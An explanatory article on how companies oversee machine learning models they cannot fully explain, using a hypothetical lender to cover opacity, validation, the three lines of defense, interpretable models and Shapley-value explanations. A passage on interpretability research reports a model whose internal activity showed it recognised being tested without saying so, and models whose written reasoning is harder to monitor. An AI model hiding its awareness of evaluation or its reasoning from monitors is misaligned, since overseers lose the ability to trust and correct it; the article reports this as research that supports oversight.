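# Internal corporate oversight of machine learning systems that managers cannot fully explain

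## What internal oversight of machine learning involves

Internal oversight of machine learning is the work that a company's own directors, managers and staff do to keep control of the models the company relies on. A model here is a system that uses rules learned from data to turn inputs into a prediction, score, text or action. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, insurers use them to price policies, and many kinds of companies now use them to write to customers.

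The people who answer for a model often cannot say why it gives the outputs it does, a condition called opacity. Directors and executives usually encounter it first, since few of them build models, but with complex models engineers face it too. A manager can read a written lending policy and approve or reject its reasoning, but cannot do the same with an opaque model. Oversight then has to rely on what people can still establish, such as which data went into the model, how often it is right and who has the authority to switch it off.

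### Learned models and written rules

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a lender's program refuses every applicant who missed three payments in the past year, somebody chose the number three. Anyone who asks why an application failed can read the rule in the code, even if the rule is a bad one.

A learned model comes about differently. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual steps for a neural network, a model made of many simple connected units. The developers collect examples whose right answers they already know: an input x, such as the details of a past borrower, and a label y, such as whether that borrower repaid. They choose an architecture, which fixes the general form of the model but leaves open its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects the next.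 They also choose a loss function L, which measures how far a prediction lies from the label. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights w, step by step, to reduce the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [L(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f_w(x) is the model's prediction for the input x. Finally, the developers try the model on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If it does well, they accept it and usually put it to use. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

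Measuring a model's accuracy does not require knowing how it gets from an input to a prediction. The test compares the model's predictions with the right answers and counts how often they agree. If they agree in 920 of 1,000 test cases, the accuracy is 92%. Explaining the model's reasoning would require an account of what all its weights do together, and training does not supply one.

Much of the machine learning process is open to view. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is not mysterious, and that students in a first course often program it themselves. Anyone with access to the finished model can also inspect its weights, though nobody can take them all in. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), even a person who knew every weight could find it almost impossible to follow how an input becomes an output, because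 the values interact. The companies that build the largest models have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that its Claude models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

A system can also be more opaque to some people than to others. A data scientist may have a fair idea of what drives a score, while the branch manager who has to defend it has no idea.

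### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year, or about 550 a day. Its data scientists have built a gradient-boosted model that scores each application for the risk that the borrower will not repay. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each a few yes-or-no questions about the applicant that lead to a number. The algorithm fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

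A data scientist can print and read any one of these trees, but several hundred added together are much harder to understand. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) observes that in random forests, a related method that also combines many trees, a reader can in principle decipher each relation inside the model but not its overall logic. The lender handles so many applications that an error affecting one in a hundred affects 2,000 applicants a year.

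The lender also uses a language model, which produces text, to answer complaints. It bought the model from another company, the provider, which built it and runs it. The lender is the deployer, the company that uses the model under its own authority. The lender's staff see the complaints, the model's answers and whatever the provider chooses to disclose.

### What a manager may not know

A manager who says "we don't understand our models" could mean any of four things, and each calls for different work.

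The most basic gap is not knowing which models exist. *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) analyzes 73 recorded talks in which practitioners described putting models into production between 2020 and 2022. Some mentioned "shadow IT", in which teams ran their own machine learning infrastructure although the company had a central provider, and sometimes ignored security standards. At the lender, an analyst in marketing might have built a small model to choose who receives offers, or the company might have bought accounting software without noticing that it contained a model. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), calls for periodic surveys of the whole institution that include vendors' models.

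A manager may know that a model exists without knowing how the company built it. Speakers in the same talks described central data stores where nobody could tell who had produced a dataset or who maintained it, and inputs that had similar names but different definitions across teams. Good records fix most of these problems. They do not explain why training on those data produced these particular weights, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), following the philosopher Søgaard, lists as "training-opacity". Stein and Raidl argue that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because the result depends on the starting weights and the data, and each adjustment affects the next. Records matter more for oversight, because a reviewer who knows which loans went into the training data can look for the kinds of borrower that were missing without knowing how training produced the weights.

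Managers may also be unable to explain why the model gave a particular output, which Søgaard calls "inference-opacity". The lender could have a complete record of how its data scientists built the scoring model and still be unable to tell a refused applicant which factors decided the score.

The last gap is not knowing when a model will fail. Accuracy on a test set measures performance only on cases that resemble the test set. One speaker quoted by Mailach and Siegmund described a model that did well in training but went "haywire" in live use. Its builder later discovered by chance that the training set contained only one stream of the data. Knowing why a model produces its results is different from knowing when it will fail. The lender might learn from its own records that the score is unreliable for self-employed applicants and never find out why. Whoever wrote the rule about three missed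 payments knows exactly how it works, but may not foresee what happens when a payment holiday changes the meaning of a missed payment.

Sometimes employees understand a model but fail to explain it to colleagues. Another speaker recalled baffling a marketing team with an almost unlabeled graph of a model's root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of its mistakes. All of these stories come from volunteers in one professional community, mostly people in leading positions, and the talks predate the spread of language models through ordinary companies. The stories are good evidence of how such gaps arise, but not of how common they are.

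### Who can decide what

The board of directors is a company's highest authority. According to a 2020 paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the board delegates the running of the company to management, determines how much risk to accept, and may set up committees to look more closely at subjects such as audit and risk. A committee can only make recommendations unless the board has given it the power to decide. According to *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the decision whether to deploy AI at all belongs to the board because it is a question of strategy, even in companies that have a chief information officer and an AI ethics committee. The board can also replace the chief executive. But its non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from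 AI*).

Executives turn the board's direction into budgets, policies and appointments. OSFI makes senior management responsible for defining who does what with models, finding people with the right skills and reporting model risk to the board. Below the executives, a product manager decides what a model is for and makes the case for it. Data scientists choose the type of model, train it and evaluate it. According to *AI Application Operations* (2026), project managers or business analysts commonly join them in deciding whether a new model goes live, to make sure it adds value.

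Validators examine models that other people built. In OSFI's scheme, they report their findings and recommend for or against approval, and a separate approver, often a committee or a senior manager, decides. Even if a validator objects, the approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards make up for them or the people involved can justify using it anyway. Internal audit, which is independent of management, takes no part in approving individual models. It reaches its own conclusions and reports them to the board, which hires and fires the head of internal audit.

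### Model risk, validation and the three lines

Model risk is the potential for loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. OSFI defines it more narrowly, in terms of adverse financial impact on the institution, though it lists effects on customers among the factors to consider when rating a model. Misuse deserves as much attention as error. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes a model that a company adopts to summarize documents and later uses to rank them. Its record as a summarizer is very weak evidence of how well it ranks. A model's materiality is how much it matters, judged by how much depends on it and what the company uses it for. The lender's scoring model is highly material, while a model that forecasts demand in the staff canteen has almost no materiality.

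Validation means checking that a model works as intended and finding its limits, both before and after deployment. This check is worth little if the model's builders do it themselves, so bank supervisors ask for independence. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

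Many companies divide this checking into three lines. The first line is the people who run a system and are responsible for its risks; at the lender, these are the head of lending and the data scientists. The second line is specialists, such as validators and compliance staff, who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board on whether the other two are doing their work.

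The lines differ mainly in their independence. Second-line staff are part of management and, according to the IIA's 2020 paper, are never fully independent of it, whoever they report to. Internal auditors answer to the board, make no management decisions and do not vouch for activities they recently ran. A new text replaced the 2020 paper on July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

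Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the new description of the second line is so broad that it also fits finance, information security and much of senior management. He asks which board decisions the scheme would change. His complaint partly applies to machine learning, where a data scientist from a neighboring team may advise on a model and then review it three months later.

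There is better evidence that the three lines are popular than that they reduce risk. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organization followed it, though the large technology companies did not appear to have adopted it when he wrote. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a small survey of perceptions that concerns internal audit alone. In that survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units.

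Critics also warn that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Model validators face this problem whenever their data and test results come from the team they are checking. Schuett argues that the scheme could reveal when nobody is responsible for a job, or when two teams each assume the other is doing it, but concedes that this argument rests on plausibility.

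### Rules from inside and outside

A company regulates itself when it writes its own rules for models and judges whether it has kept them. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have done a good deal of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy that if the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide to deploy a model, they share the decision with the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before going ahead. The quoted clause gives those bodies notice but not a veto. Anthropic wrote the procedure and can change it after consulting the trust.

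With outside regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a legislature or public authority sets the rule and can act on a breach. Supervisors' guidance can be weaker. OSFI's guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, sets out what the supervisor expects of Canadian institutions, whereas the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that failure to follow their guidance will not in itself bring criticism. Company law applies regardless of a company's own rules. Directors must act in the company's best interests, a duty that *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls flexible enough to cover AI, though courts are rarely asked to enforce it. Erpenbach argues that directors remain responsible for a decision they delegate to a system, however well they document the delegation. Even under strict outside rules, the company's own staff do most of the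 checking.

Internal oversight follows a rough order. A company needs to find out why it cannot explain a model before it can choose what to rely on instead of a full explanation. It then divides decisions between the board, the executives and the technical teams, lists its models, ranks them by risk and has independent reviewers examine them. Before a model goes into use, the company sets the tests it must pass and, if the model was bought from a supplier, decides who is responsible for it. Once the model is running, someone has to monitor it and decide when to stop it, and auditors have to check whether all of these tasks are being done. A company that already has models in use, as most do, will have to do several of them at once.

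## Finding out why a model cannot be explained

A company that cannot explain a model needs to know why before it pays for a remedy. A short course may be enough if the head of lending has never learned to read test results, but it will not help if the model combines several hundred decision trees in a way nobody can follow. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, examines opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and argues that the right solution depends on the form of opacity.

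Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret on purpose. The people looking at the system may lack the technical training to read it. Or the opacity may come from the way machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they must operate to be useful. In the last case, a company can disclose everything to well-trained people and they will still not understand the system.

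### Secrecy and lack of training

When the obstacle is secrecy, someone knows how the model works but will not disclose it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on Burrell's scheme and describe two common motives. Companies want to protect methods that were expensive to develop, and they worry that people who know how a decision is made will manipulate the inputs. Neither motive is unique to machine learning, since a company can keep a handwritten lending rule secret for the same reasons.

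Secrecy within a company can also prevent managers from explaining a model. The lender's data scientists might restrict access to the list of inputs to the scoring model because a loan broker who saw it could coach applicants. The head of lending then cannot explain a score, although a colleague could. The lender can fix this by giving a few named people access on condition that they keep the list confidential. For the complaints model, the lender has to negotiate with the provider, which holds the information.

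Lack of training is a different problem, and disclosure alone does not solve it. Selbst and Barocas point out that publishing source code is of little use to people who cannot read it. Managers can have the same trouble with test results. If the scoring model is right in 92% of test cases, but 92% of the borrowers in the test set repaid their loans, the accuracy figure alone gives no reason to use the model, because a program that predicted repayment for everybody would be right just as often. A manager can learn in an afternoon to ask how a model compares with such a program.

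The company can test whether the managers' lack of training is the obstacle by showing the same material to a trained person from another team. If that person follows it without help, the material is clear enough and the managers need training.

### Models too complex to follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas argue that secrecy and lack of expertise are old problems, and that two other properties distinguish machine learning. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that people cannot inspect or understand them in practice. They call it nonintuitive when people can read a rule but cannot sensibly explain why it should hold.

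Four mathematical properties affect how hard a model is to follow:

- **Linearity.** In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. One more year in the same job always changes the score by the same amount.
- **Monotonicity.** An input always moves the score in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Another missed payment never makes an applicant look safer.
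- **Continuity.** A small change in an input makes only a small change in the score.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of inputs, d in the formula above. People can picture a relationship between two or three variables on a graph, but not between thirty.

The lender's gradient-boosted model is difficult in all four respects. If one of its trees splits applicants at an income of 30,000 a year, applicants who earn 29,999 and 30,001 can get noticeably different scores. Unless the data scientists imposed a constraint, the score can also rise, fall and rise again as income grows. The inputs also interact. Ten inputs make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), which a patient person could examine, but three hundred make 44,850, not counting groups of three.

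Under a test that Selbst and Barocas take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, a person understands a model if they can run it in their head. Someone with a complete understanding could work out the right output for any set of inputs, while someone with a partial understanding knows only how certain inputs affect the output. A data scientist at the lender could test for partial understanding in a morning by taking 40 past applications, changing one input in each, and, before running the model, asking colleagues whether the score will go up or down. Colleagues who are right 38 times have a partial understanding that is worth writing down. If they are right 21 times, they are doing little better than tossing a coin, and the model is inscrutable to them. Selbst and Barocas consider this a minimal definition of understanding, because a person can predict what a model will do without knowing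 why.

A nonintuitive rule causes trouble even when everyone can read it. Suppose data scientists find that a lender's model gives worse scores to people who apply between two and four in the morning. They can confirm from the lender's records that these applicants repaid less often, but they still do not know why. The applicants might be shift workers with irregular pay, or people in financial distress who cannot sleep. Or one broker with poor customers might send all its applications in an overnight batch, in which case the pattern will disappear when the broker changes its software. Whether the lender should keep the rule depends on the reason for the pattern, which a clearer description of the rule would not reveal.

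Selbst and Barocas want a sensible description of the rules when a model is inscrutable, and an explanation of why the rules are what they are when it is nonintuitive. They look for that explanation in how people built the model. Useful records would cover the options the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. At the lender, a note that overnight applications come mostly from one broker would be more useful than another chart of the model's behavior.

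Selbst and Barocas argue that restricting models to causal relationships, as some critics would prefer, may not make them intuitive, because the causes of human behavior can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation. They also warn against judging rules by intuition. Intuition can catch rules that are obviously good or bad, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined. A lender would lose some of that value by deleting every strange rule, but it could end up relying on accidents in its data if it kept them all.

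Of the two problems, inscrutability has to be tackled first, because nobody can judge whether a rule makes sense until they can read it. According to Selbst and Barocas, American credit laws and the European Union's data protection regulation deal almost entirely with inscrutability. A lender could therefore give every refused applicant a lawful list of reasons without knowing whether any of them were good.

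### Explanations that the company has lost

Sometimes the company once had an explanation and lost it. For example, one of the lender's data scientists might remove postal codes from the scoring model after noticing that they stood in for ethnicity, then leave the company without recording the reason. Six months later, a successor might put the postal codes back because they improve accuracy. The lender would have lost the explanation through poor record-keeping, rather than because of anything in the model.

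Templates for recording such decisions are common, but staff do not always fill them in properly. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing one technology organization that was trying to introduce "responsible AI" procedures. They sat in on governance and project meetings and interviewed staff. One data scientist skipped the sections of a design template on fairness and validation and completed only the parts about data sources, which helped with the task at hand. Another team filled in its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. A validator who read those documents could have mistaken them for a record of how the team made its decisions.

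The study covered one organization, and the researchers worked from notes because they could not record the meetings. But the finding weakens the case for trying to reduce opacity by adding another form. In a later experiment with 29 practitioners, Nahar and colleagues gave some participants stories about severe and surprising harms that their own systems might cause. Those participants spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary examples. That is encouraging, but even a longer list of harms would not accurately record why a team built a model as it did.

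Information also disappears as it moves up through the company. Suppose the scoring model's test set has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 100 are self-employed. The model is right about 846 of the 900 employees (94%) and 74 of the self-employed borrowers (74%). The data scientists report all of this to the head of lending, who gives the executives only the overall figure of 92%. The board receives a page that shows a green light for the model. Each summary is accurate, but a director who asks why self-employed customers keep complaining will find no explanation in the board papers.

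### People who translate models for managers

Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, studied this kind of communication through six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Passi served as lead data scientist on two business projects and interviewed data scientists, product and project managers, business analysts and executives.

They found four recurring sources of tension: whether the numbers were clear, whether results fitted what people already believed, whether the data were credible and whether anyone could understand the model. Only the last is strictly about opacity. A manager who asks "why does it say that?" may want to know how the model works, but may also suspect the data or find the result hard to believe. Anyone diagnosing the problem should therefore first ask what the manager doubts, because explaining the decision trees will not reassure someone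 who thinks the income figures are wrong.

The team dealt with these doubts partly by measuring performance and partly through discussions in which people with different expertise assessed the model together. Passi and Jackson conclude that trust depended on negotiation and translation as well as on technical work. The study is good evidence of how people in a company come to trust a model, but it does not establish that the trust was justified. Passi had also helped to build some of the systems under discussion.

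People who translate a model's output for managers can alter it more than the managers realize. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police as the force introduced a learning algorithm to predict where crime would occur. Intelligence officers were responsible for passing its predictions to police managers. They began as messengers who delivered the output, then became interpreters who tried to make sense of it, and finally curators who decided what managers should receive. Like the managers, the officers could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions, and they eventually replaced the predictions with their own judgments.

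The officers' judgment may well have been better than the algorithm's. But a manager could believe that a decision rested on the algorithm when it rested on a colleague's opinion, and would then learn little about the quality of the decisions by testing the algorithm's accuracy. The lender would face the same risk if it appointed a credit analyst to explain scores to its branches. It could sample the analyst's explanations each month and check what each was based on, because an explanation based on the analyst's knowledge of the customer may be useful but does not explain the model.

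### How far developers can explain large models

More training would not have shown the Dutch officers why the algorithm made its predictions. The lender could not fully explain its complaints model even if the provider answered every question, because the developers of large language models cannot fully explain them either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI as a whole is further ahead than the effort to understand it.

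That effort is called interpretability research. Anthropic's team long aimed to break a model into parts that people could understand and then describe how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favors work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described its move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and toward solving specific problems. Two of the field's leading teams have made this goal a lower priority, so an ordinary company should not base its oversight on having a full explanation soon.

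Lindsey also gives a reason for urgency. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The lender's staff should be careful with any reasoning that comes with an answer to a complaint, since it may leave out much of what produced the answer.

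Partial explanations have improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning a language model's internal activity into readable text. The activity at one point in the model is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model learns to turn this list into a written description, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the list from the description. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original list, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

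Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Other methods supported the findings. But the training directly rewards descriptions only for letting the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being faithful. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text now support Anthropic's monitoring of models in use, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

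A convincing explanation can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper points out that several widely used AI methods, including some of the explanation tools that companies apply to ordinary models, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, even though such networks have learned nothing for an explanation to describe. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain the explanation is.

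Cammarata (2026) is less cautious, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, the simple units of a network, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If it is right, the outlook for research is much better than the two teams' change of course suggests. It would still not explain to the lender why a particular customer received a particular reply, just as reading single trees does not explain a credit score.

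Financial companies have begun to take an interest in this research. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents a podcast in which two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI by examining its internal mechanisms. A company can use such a method only if it has access to the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for several openly available models, but a lender that sends complaints to a provider's model over the internet sees only the model's replies.

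### Diagnosing the lender's two models

The quickest first step is to ask the people who built the model why it gave one particular output. If they can answer, the lender should check how information passed from them to the manager. Someone may have withheld the explanation, left it out of a summary or put it in terms the manager could not follow. If the builders have left, the lender should check their records. If they are present and have good records but still cannot answer, the model is probably inscrutable. If they can state the rule but not defend it, the rule is nonintuitive.

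A model can be opaque for several reasons at once, so it may stay opaque after one is removed. The lender might spend months persuading the provider to disclose how it trained the complaints model, then learn that the provider cannot explain individual replies either. The lender would do better to ask whether the provider can explain individual replies before negotiating over the training documents. The table shows how each cause applies to both models.

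| Cause | Symptom in the scoring model | Symptom in the complaints model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The data scientists will not show the head of lending the list of inputs | The provider will not describe its training data | Confidential access for named staff; disclosure terms in the contract |
| Lack of technical training | Managers quote 92% accuracy without asking how many borrowers repay anyway | Managers assume that a fluent reply is a correct one | Training based on the company's own test results |
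| Missing records or departed staff | Nobody knows why an earlier team removed postal codes | Nobody knows who wrote the model's standing instructions, or why they changed | Notes made when the decision is taken; a proper handover |
| Simplification on the way up | The board sees 92% overall and never the 74% for self-employed borrowers | The board sees how many complaints the model answered, but not how many replies were wrong | Results broken down by group, with known errors; direct questions from directors to the builders |
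| Inscrutability | Data scientists cannot predict whether a changed input will raise or lower a score | Neither lender nor provider can say why one reply offered a refund and a similar one did not | A simpler model if one is good enough; otherwise, evidence that does not depend on a full explanation |
| Nonintuitive rules | Everyone can see that overnight applications score worse, but nobody knows why | Staff notice that complaints typed in capitals get longer apologies, for no obvious reason | Records of how the pattern arose; checks on rival explanations; removal or correction if nobody can defend it |

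## Choosing what to rely on when a full explanation is not available

A company that cannot fully explain a model can replace it with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. It can also keep the model and apply an explanation tool, a method that indicates which inputs drove an output. Or it can leave the model unexplained and rely on evidence of how well it performs. Companies often combine these approaches, but each gives different grounds for trusting a model, and researchers disagree about which grounds are good enough for serious decisions.

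### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The two models had similar error rates.

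CORELS finds such short lists by minimizing the sum of two quantities:

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin also objects to explanation tools. Many of them build a simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the company could use it and discard the original, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. A tool that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. The imitation can also match the model's predictions while using different inputs. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data that Rudin discusses,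 so an explanation might wrongly include race as the reason for a prediction by a model that never uses race.

Rudin argues that a company need not give up accuracy by choosing a simple model when its data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as borrowers' incomes and debts. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while reading the models helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

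The comparison with COMPAS shows that a short list can match a secret formula in one county, but not that it can match the best model a lender's data scientists could build. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If an interpretable model classified 91% of the lender's 200,000 annual applications correctly and the gradient-boosted model 92%, the interpretable one would make 2,000 more mistakes a year. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal measure of interpretability that can be used to calculate this loss of accuracy. Rudin suggests requiring any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The lender could do this voluntarily, though Rudin concedes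 that good interpretable models take more effort to build and that many organizations lack analysts trained to build them.

Even a simple type of model can be hard to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what supposedly interpretable models would predict. People were less accurate when the calculation involved more operations. A decision tree with 400 branches may therefore be no more useful to a manager than the model it replaced.

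### The case for demonstrated accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argues that, in medicine, demonstrated accuracy can justify using a model that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also made mistakes by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, London trusts careful testing more than a plausible explanation. He warns that a less accurate model can miss a patient's diagnosis even if it is easy to understand.

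London sets strict conditions for this. Regulators should limit a model to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers should test it on data from several settings and compare it with existing practice before doctors use it routinely. Someone should then keep checking it as circumstances change.

One much-discussed model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and rated those with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Fewer asthmatic patients die because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the original model was right about the risk of death under normal care, and would become dangerous only if a hospital used it for a different purpose, such as deciding who could do without intensive care. That is a fair answer, but a hospital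 that had seen only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to suspect the problem.

Rudin describes a similar case in which a neural network picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word described the equipment, not the patient, so the network could have become much less accurate in a hospital with different machines. Testing in several hospitals, as London recommends, might expose such a flaw. An interpretable model would have revealed it directly, and Rudin concedes that an explanation tool would have revealed it too.

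London's argument applies less well to lending. A hospital can often find out whether a patient had the disease, but a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so its accuracy figure covers only the people it accepted. Refused applicants may also be entitled to reasons, which a high accuracy rate does not provide.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the medical arguments for and against explainability. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a person makes the final decision, much depends on whether they can notice when the system is wrong.

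### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

A company that uses an explanation tool hopes to keep the more accurate model and still have reasons for its outputs. Many of these tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between the prediction for one applicant and a baseline. SHAP is the best-known software for this.

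Suppose an applicant to the lender has a low income and several missed payments. The predicted chance of default is 6% without either fact, 9% with income alone, 10% with missed payments alone and 18% with both. To leave out a fact, the tool substitutes values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions.

The effect of each fact depends on which one the tool adds first, so it calculates both orders and takes the average.

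| Order | Rise from income | Rise from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 9 − 6 = 3 points | 18 − 9 = 9 points |
| Missed payments first | 18 − 10 = 8 points | 10 − 6 = 4 points |
| Average | 5.5 points | 6.5 points |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 12 points, the full rise from 6% to 18%. On its own, one fact raises the prediction by 3 points and the other by 4. The remaining 5 points come from the combination, and the method divides them equally between the two facts. Anyone who sees only "5.5 and 6.5" cannot tell that the model treats the combination as especially risky.

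For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

Φ_j = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j added) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every group J of the other inputs, |J| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(J) is the average prediction when the tool fixes only those inputs at the applicant's values. With two inputs, each bracketed weight is ½, which gives the simple averages in the table. With 30 inputs, each input has 2²⁹ groups, about 537 million. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore estimate the answer from samples, but there is a faster routine for models made of decision trees.

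### What the contributions do not show

The 6.5 points do not show that missed payments cause default. An illness unknown to the lender might have caused the missed payments and might also cause a default. For the same reason, a pay rise would not necessarily make the applicant 5.5 points safer.

The numbers are also not evidence that 18% is correct. If bad training data had led the model to predict 40%, the tool would have divided the larger rise just as neatly.

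Explanations of single decisions also reveal little about other applicants. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical test for this. It starts with all the models that a user considers possible and keeps those that give the same prediction for one case. It then keeps only the models that would also produce the same explanation. It calls the explanation uninformative if this second step leaves as many possible ways to classify other cases as there were before.

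SHAP explanations are provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative when the trees are shallow. Each tree in a lender's model may be shallow, but several hundred of them added together can behave like one very deep tree. The lender therefore cannot assume that an explanation for one applicant shows how the model would treat another with the same income and no missed payments. A better way to find out is to change the input and run the model again.

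The proof concerns what a user can strictly rule out, so an explanation that fails this test may still point to something worth investigating. Günther and colleagues see less of a problem when people use the tools to explore data or find bugs. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect to be able to rely on the explanation.

### When explanations disagree

Explanation tools can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often run into disagreements between explanations. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy favored refusal according to one explanation and approval according to another.

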